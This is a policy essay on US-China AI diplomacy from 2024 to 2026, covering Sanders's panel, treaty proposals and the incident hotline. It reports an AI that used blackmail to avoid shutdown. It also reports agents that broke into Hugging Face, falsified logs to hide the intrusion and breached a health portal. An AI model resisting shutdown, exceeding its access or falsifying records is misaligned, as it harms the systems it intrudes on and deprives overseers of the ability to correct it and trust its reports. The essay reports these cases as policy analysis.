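| Tegmark | Safety standards that AI companies must meet before they sell a product; no race to superintelligence | Reagan and Gorbachev did not trust each other but both wanted to avoid a nuclear war |
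| Krueger | An American approach to China and other countries to stop the race | None |
| Zeng | No AI control of nuclear weapons; independent scientists; concrete and feasible measures | Only as weapons that AI must not control |
| Xue | "Safe zones" for joint work on safety; help for countries without advanced AI | None |

Only Sanders used the word "treaty". He later asked what history teaches about how countries can deal with an existential crisis, and invited the two speakers in China to answer first. They had an obvious chance to propose an arms control agreement, but neither did. Zeng said the world now agrees that AI should not decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and that countries need to act on this consensus. Xue talked about cooperation on safety standards.

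*US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), an account by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, attributes the parallel with Cold War arms control to the "participants" together, but in the transcript it comes from Sanders and Tegmark. Because Xue heads the institute, the wording suggests that he does not mind the comparison, but it is not evidence that he made it.

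The institute also published its own text of Xue's answers, *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). It differs from what he said at the panel and includes a question about geopolitical rivalry, the "big elephant in the room", that Sanders did not ask in those words. The text may have started as prepared notes. It adds "protocols for emergencies" to the subjects on which the two countries could work together, but it does not add a treaty, so Xue probably did not leave one out at the panel just because he was speaking live.

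Zeng and Xue nevertheless support a stronger limit than they asked for at the Capitol. Zeng told the panel that he, Xue and Tegmark supported the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. A worldwide prohibition would need some agreement between states, but neither man described one.

### Whether mathematics rules out a safe AI

Zeng argued that people should stop work on superintelligence because they have no scientific evidence that it can be kept safe and no practical way to keep it safe. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as in medicine, where a company must show that a drug is safe. Developers can object that nobody can test a machine that does not exist. They can test weaker systems, but these may behave differently from a system that has surpassed people.

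He then told the panel that a completely safe AI may be impossible, and drew his reason from the history of mathematics. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to base all of mathematics on one set of axioms that was consistent, meaning free of contradictions, and complete, meaning able to settle every statement. He also hoped that mathematics was decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure could tell which statements follow from the axioms. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a machine can list and that covers ordinary arithmetic leaves some statements unsettled. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every possible computer program, whether the program will eventually stop.

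Turing's result implies that no checker can correctly sort every program into safe and unsafe. For any program M, someone could write a new program that runs M in isolation and, if M ever stops, deletes a hospital's records. The new program is unsafe exactly when M stops, so a checker that always sorted such programs correctly would also reveal whether any given M stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

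But this rules out only a single method that works for all programs, not a proof about a particular program. It is easy to prove that a program which prints the date and then stops will never delete a hospital's records. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a much harder proof, showing that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, behaves as its specification requires. Engineers can also run only programs they have proved safe, although they would then reject some safe programs for which they had found no proof.

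A proof is easier still when the specification is narrow. Suppose an AI advises missile officers, and a short program sits between it and the launch system. The program passes on an order only after two officers have turned their keys. Engineers could prove that no order gets through the program without both keys, whatever the AI does. They would have to assume that the hardware works and that there is no other route to the missiles. The proof would not show that the officers had a good reason to turn their keys, because the AI might have deceived them. Still, it would support one definite rule about nuclear weapons, and Gödel's and Turing's results do not rule out such a proof.

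Zeng's inference therefore fails for a particular system with a limited specification. His advice to make AI as safe as possible without expecting perfection is still sensible, but for other reasons. Nobody knows how to write "causes no catastrophe" as a mathematical condition, and the largest models have far too many parameters for present methods of proof. Unlike a theorem, these are obstacles that researchers might overcome one day.

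The difference affects when a ban on superintelligence could end. If Zeng demanded proof of complete safety, and no such proof could exist, the ban would last forever. He evidently does not want that, because he hopes for an altruistic superintelligence after a scientific breakthrough. He must therefore be willing to accept some remaining risk, but he did not tell the panel how much.

### "AI is a mirror"

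Zeng's institute sorted AI risks into 94 classes for ForesightSafety Bench, and he told the panel that every one of them has a counterpart in human society. He concluded that AI learns its dangerous behaviour from human data, and predicted that it could eventually use every kind of human misconduct. He therefore argued that people should change their own behaviour first. If they treated weaker species with more compassion, they would set a better example for a machine that might one day be stronger than they are.

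The idea explains some behaviour well. Tegmark had just described an experiment like Anthropic's, in which an AI used blackmail to avoid being shut down. Human writing contains many accounts of blackmail, so a model trained on it may have learned the method there. But Tegmark also mentioned that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted nearly twenty years ago that a sufficiently clever machine with any goal at all would avoid being switched off too soon. By that reasoning, an AI can have a motive to resist shutdown without picking up any human vice.

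The list of 94 classes cannot settle the matter either. Because people drew it up, it contains only dangers they have thought of, and many of those are bound to resemble things people already do to each other.

Improving human conduct would probably be a slow remedy. Attitudes to animals change over generations, while Krueger expects superintelligence within years. A good human example might also have little effect on present systems, which by Zeng's own account process information without understanding good and evil. He thinks their design is wrong and that an altruistic machine needs a new one. Governments could jointly fund research into such a design, but they could hardly negotiate over how compassionate their citizens should become.

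### Xue on slow rules, the race and "safe zones"

Xue gave three reasons why international efforts on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be. People are uncertain about the risks and may not foresee them. Governance changes much more slowly than technology, a gap he called the "pacing problem". And geopolitics makes it hard for the main AI countries to design safeguards together.

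Krueger thinks the biggest obstacle is a lack of interest and will, caused by ignorance of how worried the experts are. He pointed out that Washington had never seriously asked Beijing to stop. If he is right, better-informed leaders should start to negotiate, but Xue's explanation implies that they might still refuse, because each would fear giving the other an advantage. Tegmark was more hopeful. He argued that neither government wants to be overthrown by a machine, so once security officials grasp the danger, both will have a reason to hold back even if they don't trust each other.

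Asked about China's domestic approach, Xue described "agile" governance, in which regulators act quickly, accept that the first rules will have gaps, and update them later. They work with companies to identify risks and avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public interest. China began with general principles, then passed laws on data and cybersecurity, and later added rules for particular technologies such as chatbots. Xue admitted that the system still has weaknesses.

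This is a reasonable answer to the pacing problem when mistakes are reversible. If a rule on fake news turns out to be too loose, the regulator can tighten it the following year, but that would not be possible after people lost control of a superintelligence. The method also works less well between countries, because a Chinese ministry can revise its own rules alone but a change to a treaty needs the other side's consent.

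In his most quoted remark, Xue called the idea of a US-China AI race an "inaccurate narrative". He accepted that many leading companies come from the two countries, but said a disruptive invention could change this, as has happened in other industries. He instead described a worldwide competition to make the best model that is also safe and reliable.

Xue's remark is hard to accept as a description of 2026, because the two countries have most of the frontier computing power and both governments talk openly about leading. He is right that companies also race against domestic rivals, so OpenAI would face pressure from Anthropic even if China had no AI industry. The remark makes more sense as advice, because official talk of a race makes each government less likely to expect restraint from the other.

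Without denying the rivalry, he proposed "safe zones" within it, where scientists from both countries would develop safety standards, technology and protocols. His reason was that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". That is true of a loss of control or an AI-assisted pandemic, which would cross borders, but less true of a faulty hospital system in one city.

Some subjects would fit in such a zone more easily than others. American and Chinese researchers could compare ways of testing whether a model copies itself without revealing how to build a better one. Sharing a method that makes agents follow instructions more reliably would be harder, because it would also make a military agent more useful. According to Tsinghua's summary of the panel, Xue proposed mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risks, though these proposals are not in the transcript.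 Both would require each country to rely on the other's tests or data, so they are closer to verification than to an exchange between scientists.

### The American attacks and the replies

The criticism began before the panel did. On 27 April, the date given in Newsquawk's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent criticises Senator Sanders over AI regulations* (2026), Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Responsible Statecraft reports that he also argued AI would be less safe if any other country set the global standard.

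Fox News focused on the guests' links to the Chinese state, noting that the science ministry backs the expert committee on which both men sit and that Xue helped set up CnAISDA. It quoted Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, who said he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but that Americans should not discuss them in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party. Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican, pointed out that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the start-up Manus and restricted its founders from leaving China during the review. In his view, China was shutting out American companies while Sanders was offering it a say on AI.

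In *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, Stoll links Tsinghua to the Chinese military and to cyber-espionage against the United States. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* claims that Beijing appears to be running a campaign against American data centres through Sanders.

These facts support a serious argument that an American audience may hear a sincere warning about AI but learn little about what the Chinese state does with it. China would gain if American laboratories slowed down and Chinese ones did not, and people who advise the Chinese government are not free to attack it at a meeting abroad. Neither Xue nor Zeng discussed Chinese military AI or surveillance at the panel, and Sanders did not ask about either. A reader who commented under the transcript regretted that nobody had mentioned the danger of a political elite using AI to stay in power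 permanently.

Sanders's domestic programme adds to the worry. In March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed an immediate halt to building and upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes broader rules. The halt would not bind China. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, called the idea "idiocy" and said it would give China an edge.

The transcript gives less support to the accusation that foreigners were telling Americans how to regulate. It was Tegmark who proposed American rules, when he complained that the United States regulates sandwich shops more strictly than AI. Xue explained Chinese regulation because Sanders asked him to, and did not recommend that Congress copy it. The *Washington Post* editorial "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous" was also imprecise about what the panelists said. According to Pekingnology, the editorial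 board wrote that Zeng and Xue had made the case for involving the United Nations in creating guardrails. China's government does want that, but at the panel Xue listed UN bodies among the efforts that had not worked well enough, and Zeng mentioned the UN only to recall his own briefing to the Security Council.

The guests' official posts, which Sanders read out when he introduced them, are a reason to check what they say. But Tegmark and Krueger gave a bleaker version of their central warning, so it does not depend on their word. Zeng's wish to stop superintelligence also goes beyond anything Beijing has accepted for its own laboratories. The appearance of two academics by video link is not evidence that China was working through Sanders, who had proposed the data centre moratorium a month before the panel.

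Sanders has used the same kind of argument as his critics. When the *Washington Post* called a different proposal his "worst idea yet", he replied that the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, was spending $200 billion on AI and robotics, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Bezos's spending is a reason to read the paper's editorials carefully, and Xue's committee positions are a reason to listen to him carefully, but neither shows that their arguments are wrong.

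Sanders answered the attacks on the panel by telling reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could sit down together too (Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026)). Bessent himself was soon discussing AI safety with the Chinese. Lawder, a Reuters reporter, quotes him as saying at the Beijing summit in May that he wanted as much innovation as possible together with the highest level of safety. His position was not necessarily inconsistent, since an official who can bargain with chips and tariffs can ask for something in return, while a senator's panel cannot. But it means that he and Sanders disagreed less about whether to talk to China than about who should do it and on what terms.

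Bessent's point about standards also has a practical limit. Washington can write rules for American companies and for countries that depend on American chips, but it cannot make a Chinese laboratory build a working off switch unless Beijing agrees.

### From regret to a treaty proposal

At the panel, Bernie Sanders regretted that no treaty existed, but he did not propose one until 11 May, shortly before Trump met Xi in Beijing. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, from his Senate office, he asked the two presidents to let top scientists share technical information and develop red lines, to ensure that AI models are safe, and to make progress towards a treaty that bans superintelligence. He defined superintelligence as an artificial mind smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control.

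On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Companies that broke the law would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with sentences for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

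*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence much more broadly than Sanders did in May. Its definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call such a system AGI. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president said it might qualify as AGI. A ban with this definition could therefore apply to a product already in use, and a treaty with the same definition would require both countries to withdraw existing models.

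Abroad, the bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence by pursuing international agreements, coordinating with allies and using export controls. These tools could conflict, because export controls might slow a Chinese project, but China has treated them as a reason not to discuss safety.

Sanders made his fullest appeal after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. On 12 September he replied that a driver heading for a cliff brakes rather than just easing off the accelerator, according to Zee News' *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to ‘hit the brakes’ on AI* (2026). In a post on 20 September, Sanders (2026) urged Trump to make "the deal of the century" with Xi, a comprehensive treaty to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He compared this to Reagan and Gorbachev's negotiations on nuclear arms.

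Reagan and Gorbachev's INF Treaty eliminated missiles that inspectors could count and watch being destroyed. Sanders's treaty would ban a machine that nobody has built yet, so inspectors would have to look for the work that leads to it. His May statement and September posts include no plan for this and no terms for ending the pause. Chang Jun Yan, who teaches military studies in Singapore, told the BBC that a US-China deal on AI would be "next to impossible" because each state regards AI as part of its core national security (Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*).

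On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and again demanded a pause and a ban. His speech followed an announcement that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models for fear of losing control (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). He plans to reintroduce his bill in January 2027, when he will have a Senate majority behind him (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026). That majority includes Warner and may not agree on a pause. Even if it did, Trump could veto the bill. A treaty would be harder, because only the president can negotiate one and two-thirds of the Senate must approve it.

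## 2024 to 2026: what Washington and Beijing have agreed

Sanders wants a treaty, but the American and Chinese governments have so far agreed on much less. The table lists their known understandings on AI up to 4 December 2026.

| Meeting | What they agreed | Written down? | Does it limit either country? | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond an exchange of views | Separate accounts | No | White House and State Department; Chinese foreign ministry |
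| Lima, November 2024 | People decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Yes, in each government's own account | Yes, but with no checks | Nobody named |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To start government talks on AI | China announced it | No | Bessent for the United States, according to reports in July |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Yes, in each government's own list of results | No | Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue; nobody named for the channel |
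| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People take part in major military decisions, according to Bessent | No | Unclear | Nobody named |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. The results were modest, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The two sides issued no joint statement. In separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions.

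Part of the trouble was that the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings calls this a mismatch. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. This would help to explain why the Chinese side reportedly refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its chip controls, since diplomats responsible for the whole relationship can trade one subject against another.

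On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed on their first rule about AI. The White House said they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). Neither country was known to want a machine to make that decision.

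Biden left office two months later, and neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post behind it survived the change of government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how they were staffed. A former American official quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but found the team not particularly interested.

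### Beijing, May 2026

Interest returned in the spring of 2026 because of Mythos, the model Anthropic had withheld from the public. American officials said that alarm about it in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

At about that time, Bessent said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. He added that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the guardrails and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. China was unlikely to accept rules on those terms but had its own reasons to talk. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by ThePrint before the September talks, said Chinese officials were concerned about whether the United States regulates its most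 advanced models enough. He said both sides wanted to be able to manage a crisis that crossed borders.

In Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, and China announced the dialogue after the visit. The White House listed other results in its fact sheet, including China's purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft, farm exports, rare earths and new boards for trade and investment. The summary of the fact sheet in the Hindustan Times article *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* does not mention AI. At the end of August, Xiao wrote that Beijing had still not published clear aims for the talks, which left Americans to propose many of the subjects.

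The first round of talks took four months to arrange. Paul Triolo, a consultant, did not expect it to solve any major problem, but he thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

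OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so neither Washington nor Beijing had to explain anything to the other. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure instead, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. He thought a hotline could help, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

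The dates of the July attack show how hard it would be to give that assurance. The agents attacked from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to the technical report it published in August. Until then, even OpenAI could not have told anyone that the attack was an accident.

If the victim had been a Chinese power company, an American official answering the hotline would have truthfully denied knowing of any attack. An official covering up a deliberate attack would have said the same. A hotline would therefore have helped little in that first week unless OpenAI had detected the escape sooner.

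### Washington, September 2026

Bessent and He Lifeng led the first round of talks in the United States in September, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that their teams discussed AI alongside trade. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

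Trump then received Xi at the White House. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*. Late on 25 September, however, the US government published its list of results, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI, which differ in a few places:

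| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | To communicate about "SI incidents" | To communicate about "AI incidents" |

The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept "AI" in its English text. Both terms refer to AI in general.

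Both texts have more important omissions. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. Neither text limits what a laboratory may build. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wanted no such limits and wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

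Bessent and He also run the trade talks. They are more senior than the officials who led the Geneva delegations, and they already meet regularly. But the arrangement makes talks on AI more vulnerable to a trade dispute, and neither man commands armed forces. The Chinese foreign ministry, which led China's delegation in Geneva, now seems less involved. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet, the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn.

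Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a fuller agenda in *What Will China and the US Discuss in November's AI Dialogue*. In the article, people involved on the Chinese side say that there was very little time in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The article suggests first agreeing on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. The two countries would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report.

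A penalty for silence would make the channel stronger than most confidence-building measures, because each government would have a duty to use it. The article also calls for more countries to have a voice in discussions about AI, which would be hard to reconcile with Kratsios's position.

### How the incident channel could work

Kyle Chan of Brookings gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American company's agent did this in China, the company would first have to notice and tell the US government. Triolo told VOA that both countries would therefore need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and they would probably need technical staff to do this.

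The threshold would greatly affect how often the two governments used the channel. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. A break-in like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold would give earlier warning, but it could make important messages easier to miss among minor ones.

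Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If either affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, she says, both leaders should hear of it quickly.

Each report could also reveal something useful to the other side. To explain how an agent escaped, a company might have to describe a weakness in its defences or an ability it had kept secret. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

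Chinese leaders and officials have often not taken American calls during crises. The American and Chinese presidents got a direct line in 1998, but a year later Jiang Zemin refused to speak to Bill Clinton for several days after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. When a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls for about twelve hours. They refused American calls again during the balloon incident of 2023. None of these failures was technical, so better equipment would not have prevented them.

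Unlike those calls, a notice about an AI incident can be useful even if the recipient doesn't reply. If American staff knew which internet addresses a runaway agent was using, they could send a list, and Chinese engineers could limit the damage by blocking those addresses while their leaders were still deciding what to say.

A message meant to prevent retaliation is harder, because it has to reach someone with the authority to hold back, and that person has to believe it. The Hugging Face agents falsified logs, so even an honest company might pass on false evidence.

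Chinese and US military contacts were working normally in November 2026. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and officers discussed safety at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But China had called off talks under the same maritime agreement in 2022, so the Shanghai meetings show only what was already known, that the two armed forces talk when relations are calm.

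### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These were American expectations and did not commit either government to anything.

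Testing before release could become a more demanding subject than incident reports. Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Companies could carry on as before if the governments only compared testing methods, but a shared minimum standard would affect when they could sell their products.

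Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed on AI. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The Chinese account does not mention any agreement on military AI.

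Bessent announced such an agreement on CNBC the next day, but described it in several ways. He said people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

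These versions would have very different effects. Many warships have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a person would react too slowly. A rule about "any" military decision could forbid these guns if they used AI, while a rule about "major" operations probably would not. "Involved" is also weaker than the "human control" of the Lima statement. An officer who spends a few seconds approving each of hundreds of targets suggested by a computer is involved but has little control.

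No written statement released after the talks mentions the understanding, according to VOA. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. He also said that he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good, according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). These remarks suggest that the two leaders discussed limits, but they do not show which version of the rule Xi accepted, if he accepted any.

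Meanwhile, the armed forces of both countries are using more AI. On 30 September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The same month China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, according to The Straits Times. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure will rely on a machine's recommendations.

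Domestic law could give the understanding more force. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability in the US military's use of AI, but Congress has not passed either, and neither would bind China.

According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, Xi also proposed a crisis communication mechanism for the United States, China and Russia when the three leaders met that day. The leaders did not announce an agreement to create one.

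In September, both governments published 27 November as the date for the next round of the AI dialogue. United Daily News reported that they had confirmed the date and were preparing for the round through their trade consultations. It is unclear whether the round took place. Trump and Xi may meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The comparison with the 1963 hotline

American and Soviet officials signed their hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, with an annex specifying the circuits and the equipment at each end. The line was working by 30 August, ten weeks later. The AI channel between Washington and Beijing began as a single sentence in each government's list of results. More than seven weeks after the Washington summit, an investor quoted by The Straits Times was still asking who would sit at each end.

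The AI channel and the 1963 hotline are both confidence-building measures, but the AI channel depends on companies in a way the hotline did not. Kennedy and Khrushchev each knew whether they had ordered an attack, and their governments owned all the missiles. An American or Chinese leader might not know that a private company's AI agents were loose in the other country's networks.

The hotline agreement also came weeks before the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but it did not cause the treaty, which negotiators had been discussing since 1958. The United States and China have no comparable negotiation on AI for the channel to support. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the present relationship allows. Chan calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

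### Whether researchers shaped the agreements

An incident channel resembles what researchers have proposed. In 2024 the scientists who met in Venice asked states to report AI incidents through an international body, and in April 2026 those who met in London asked the United States and China to share information about attacks. Jiang Tianjiao and Xiao Qian published proposals for a military hotline and emergency contact points in August and September 2026, after officials had begun discussing a channel in May. The officials gave Mythos as the reason, so a new model probably did more than any joint statement to get the governments to resume talks.

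The Lima rule also has an official source. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. Chinese and American experts may have made the idea easier for Beijing to accept, but no published record shows that they did.

The best direct evidence of influence is a Straits Times report that the work of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue helps to inform official discussions. This suggests the dialogue has access to officials, but does not connect it to any specific wording the governments agreed on. Nor have the governments adopted its more precise proposals. For example, the understanding Bessent announced in November does not include the shared definition of "meaningful human control" that Jiang had asked for.
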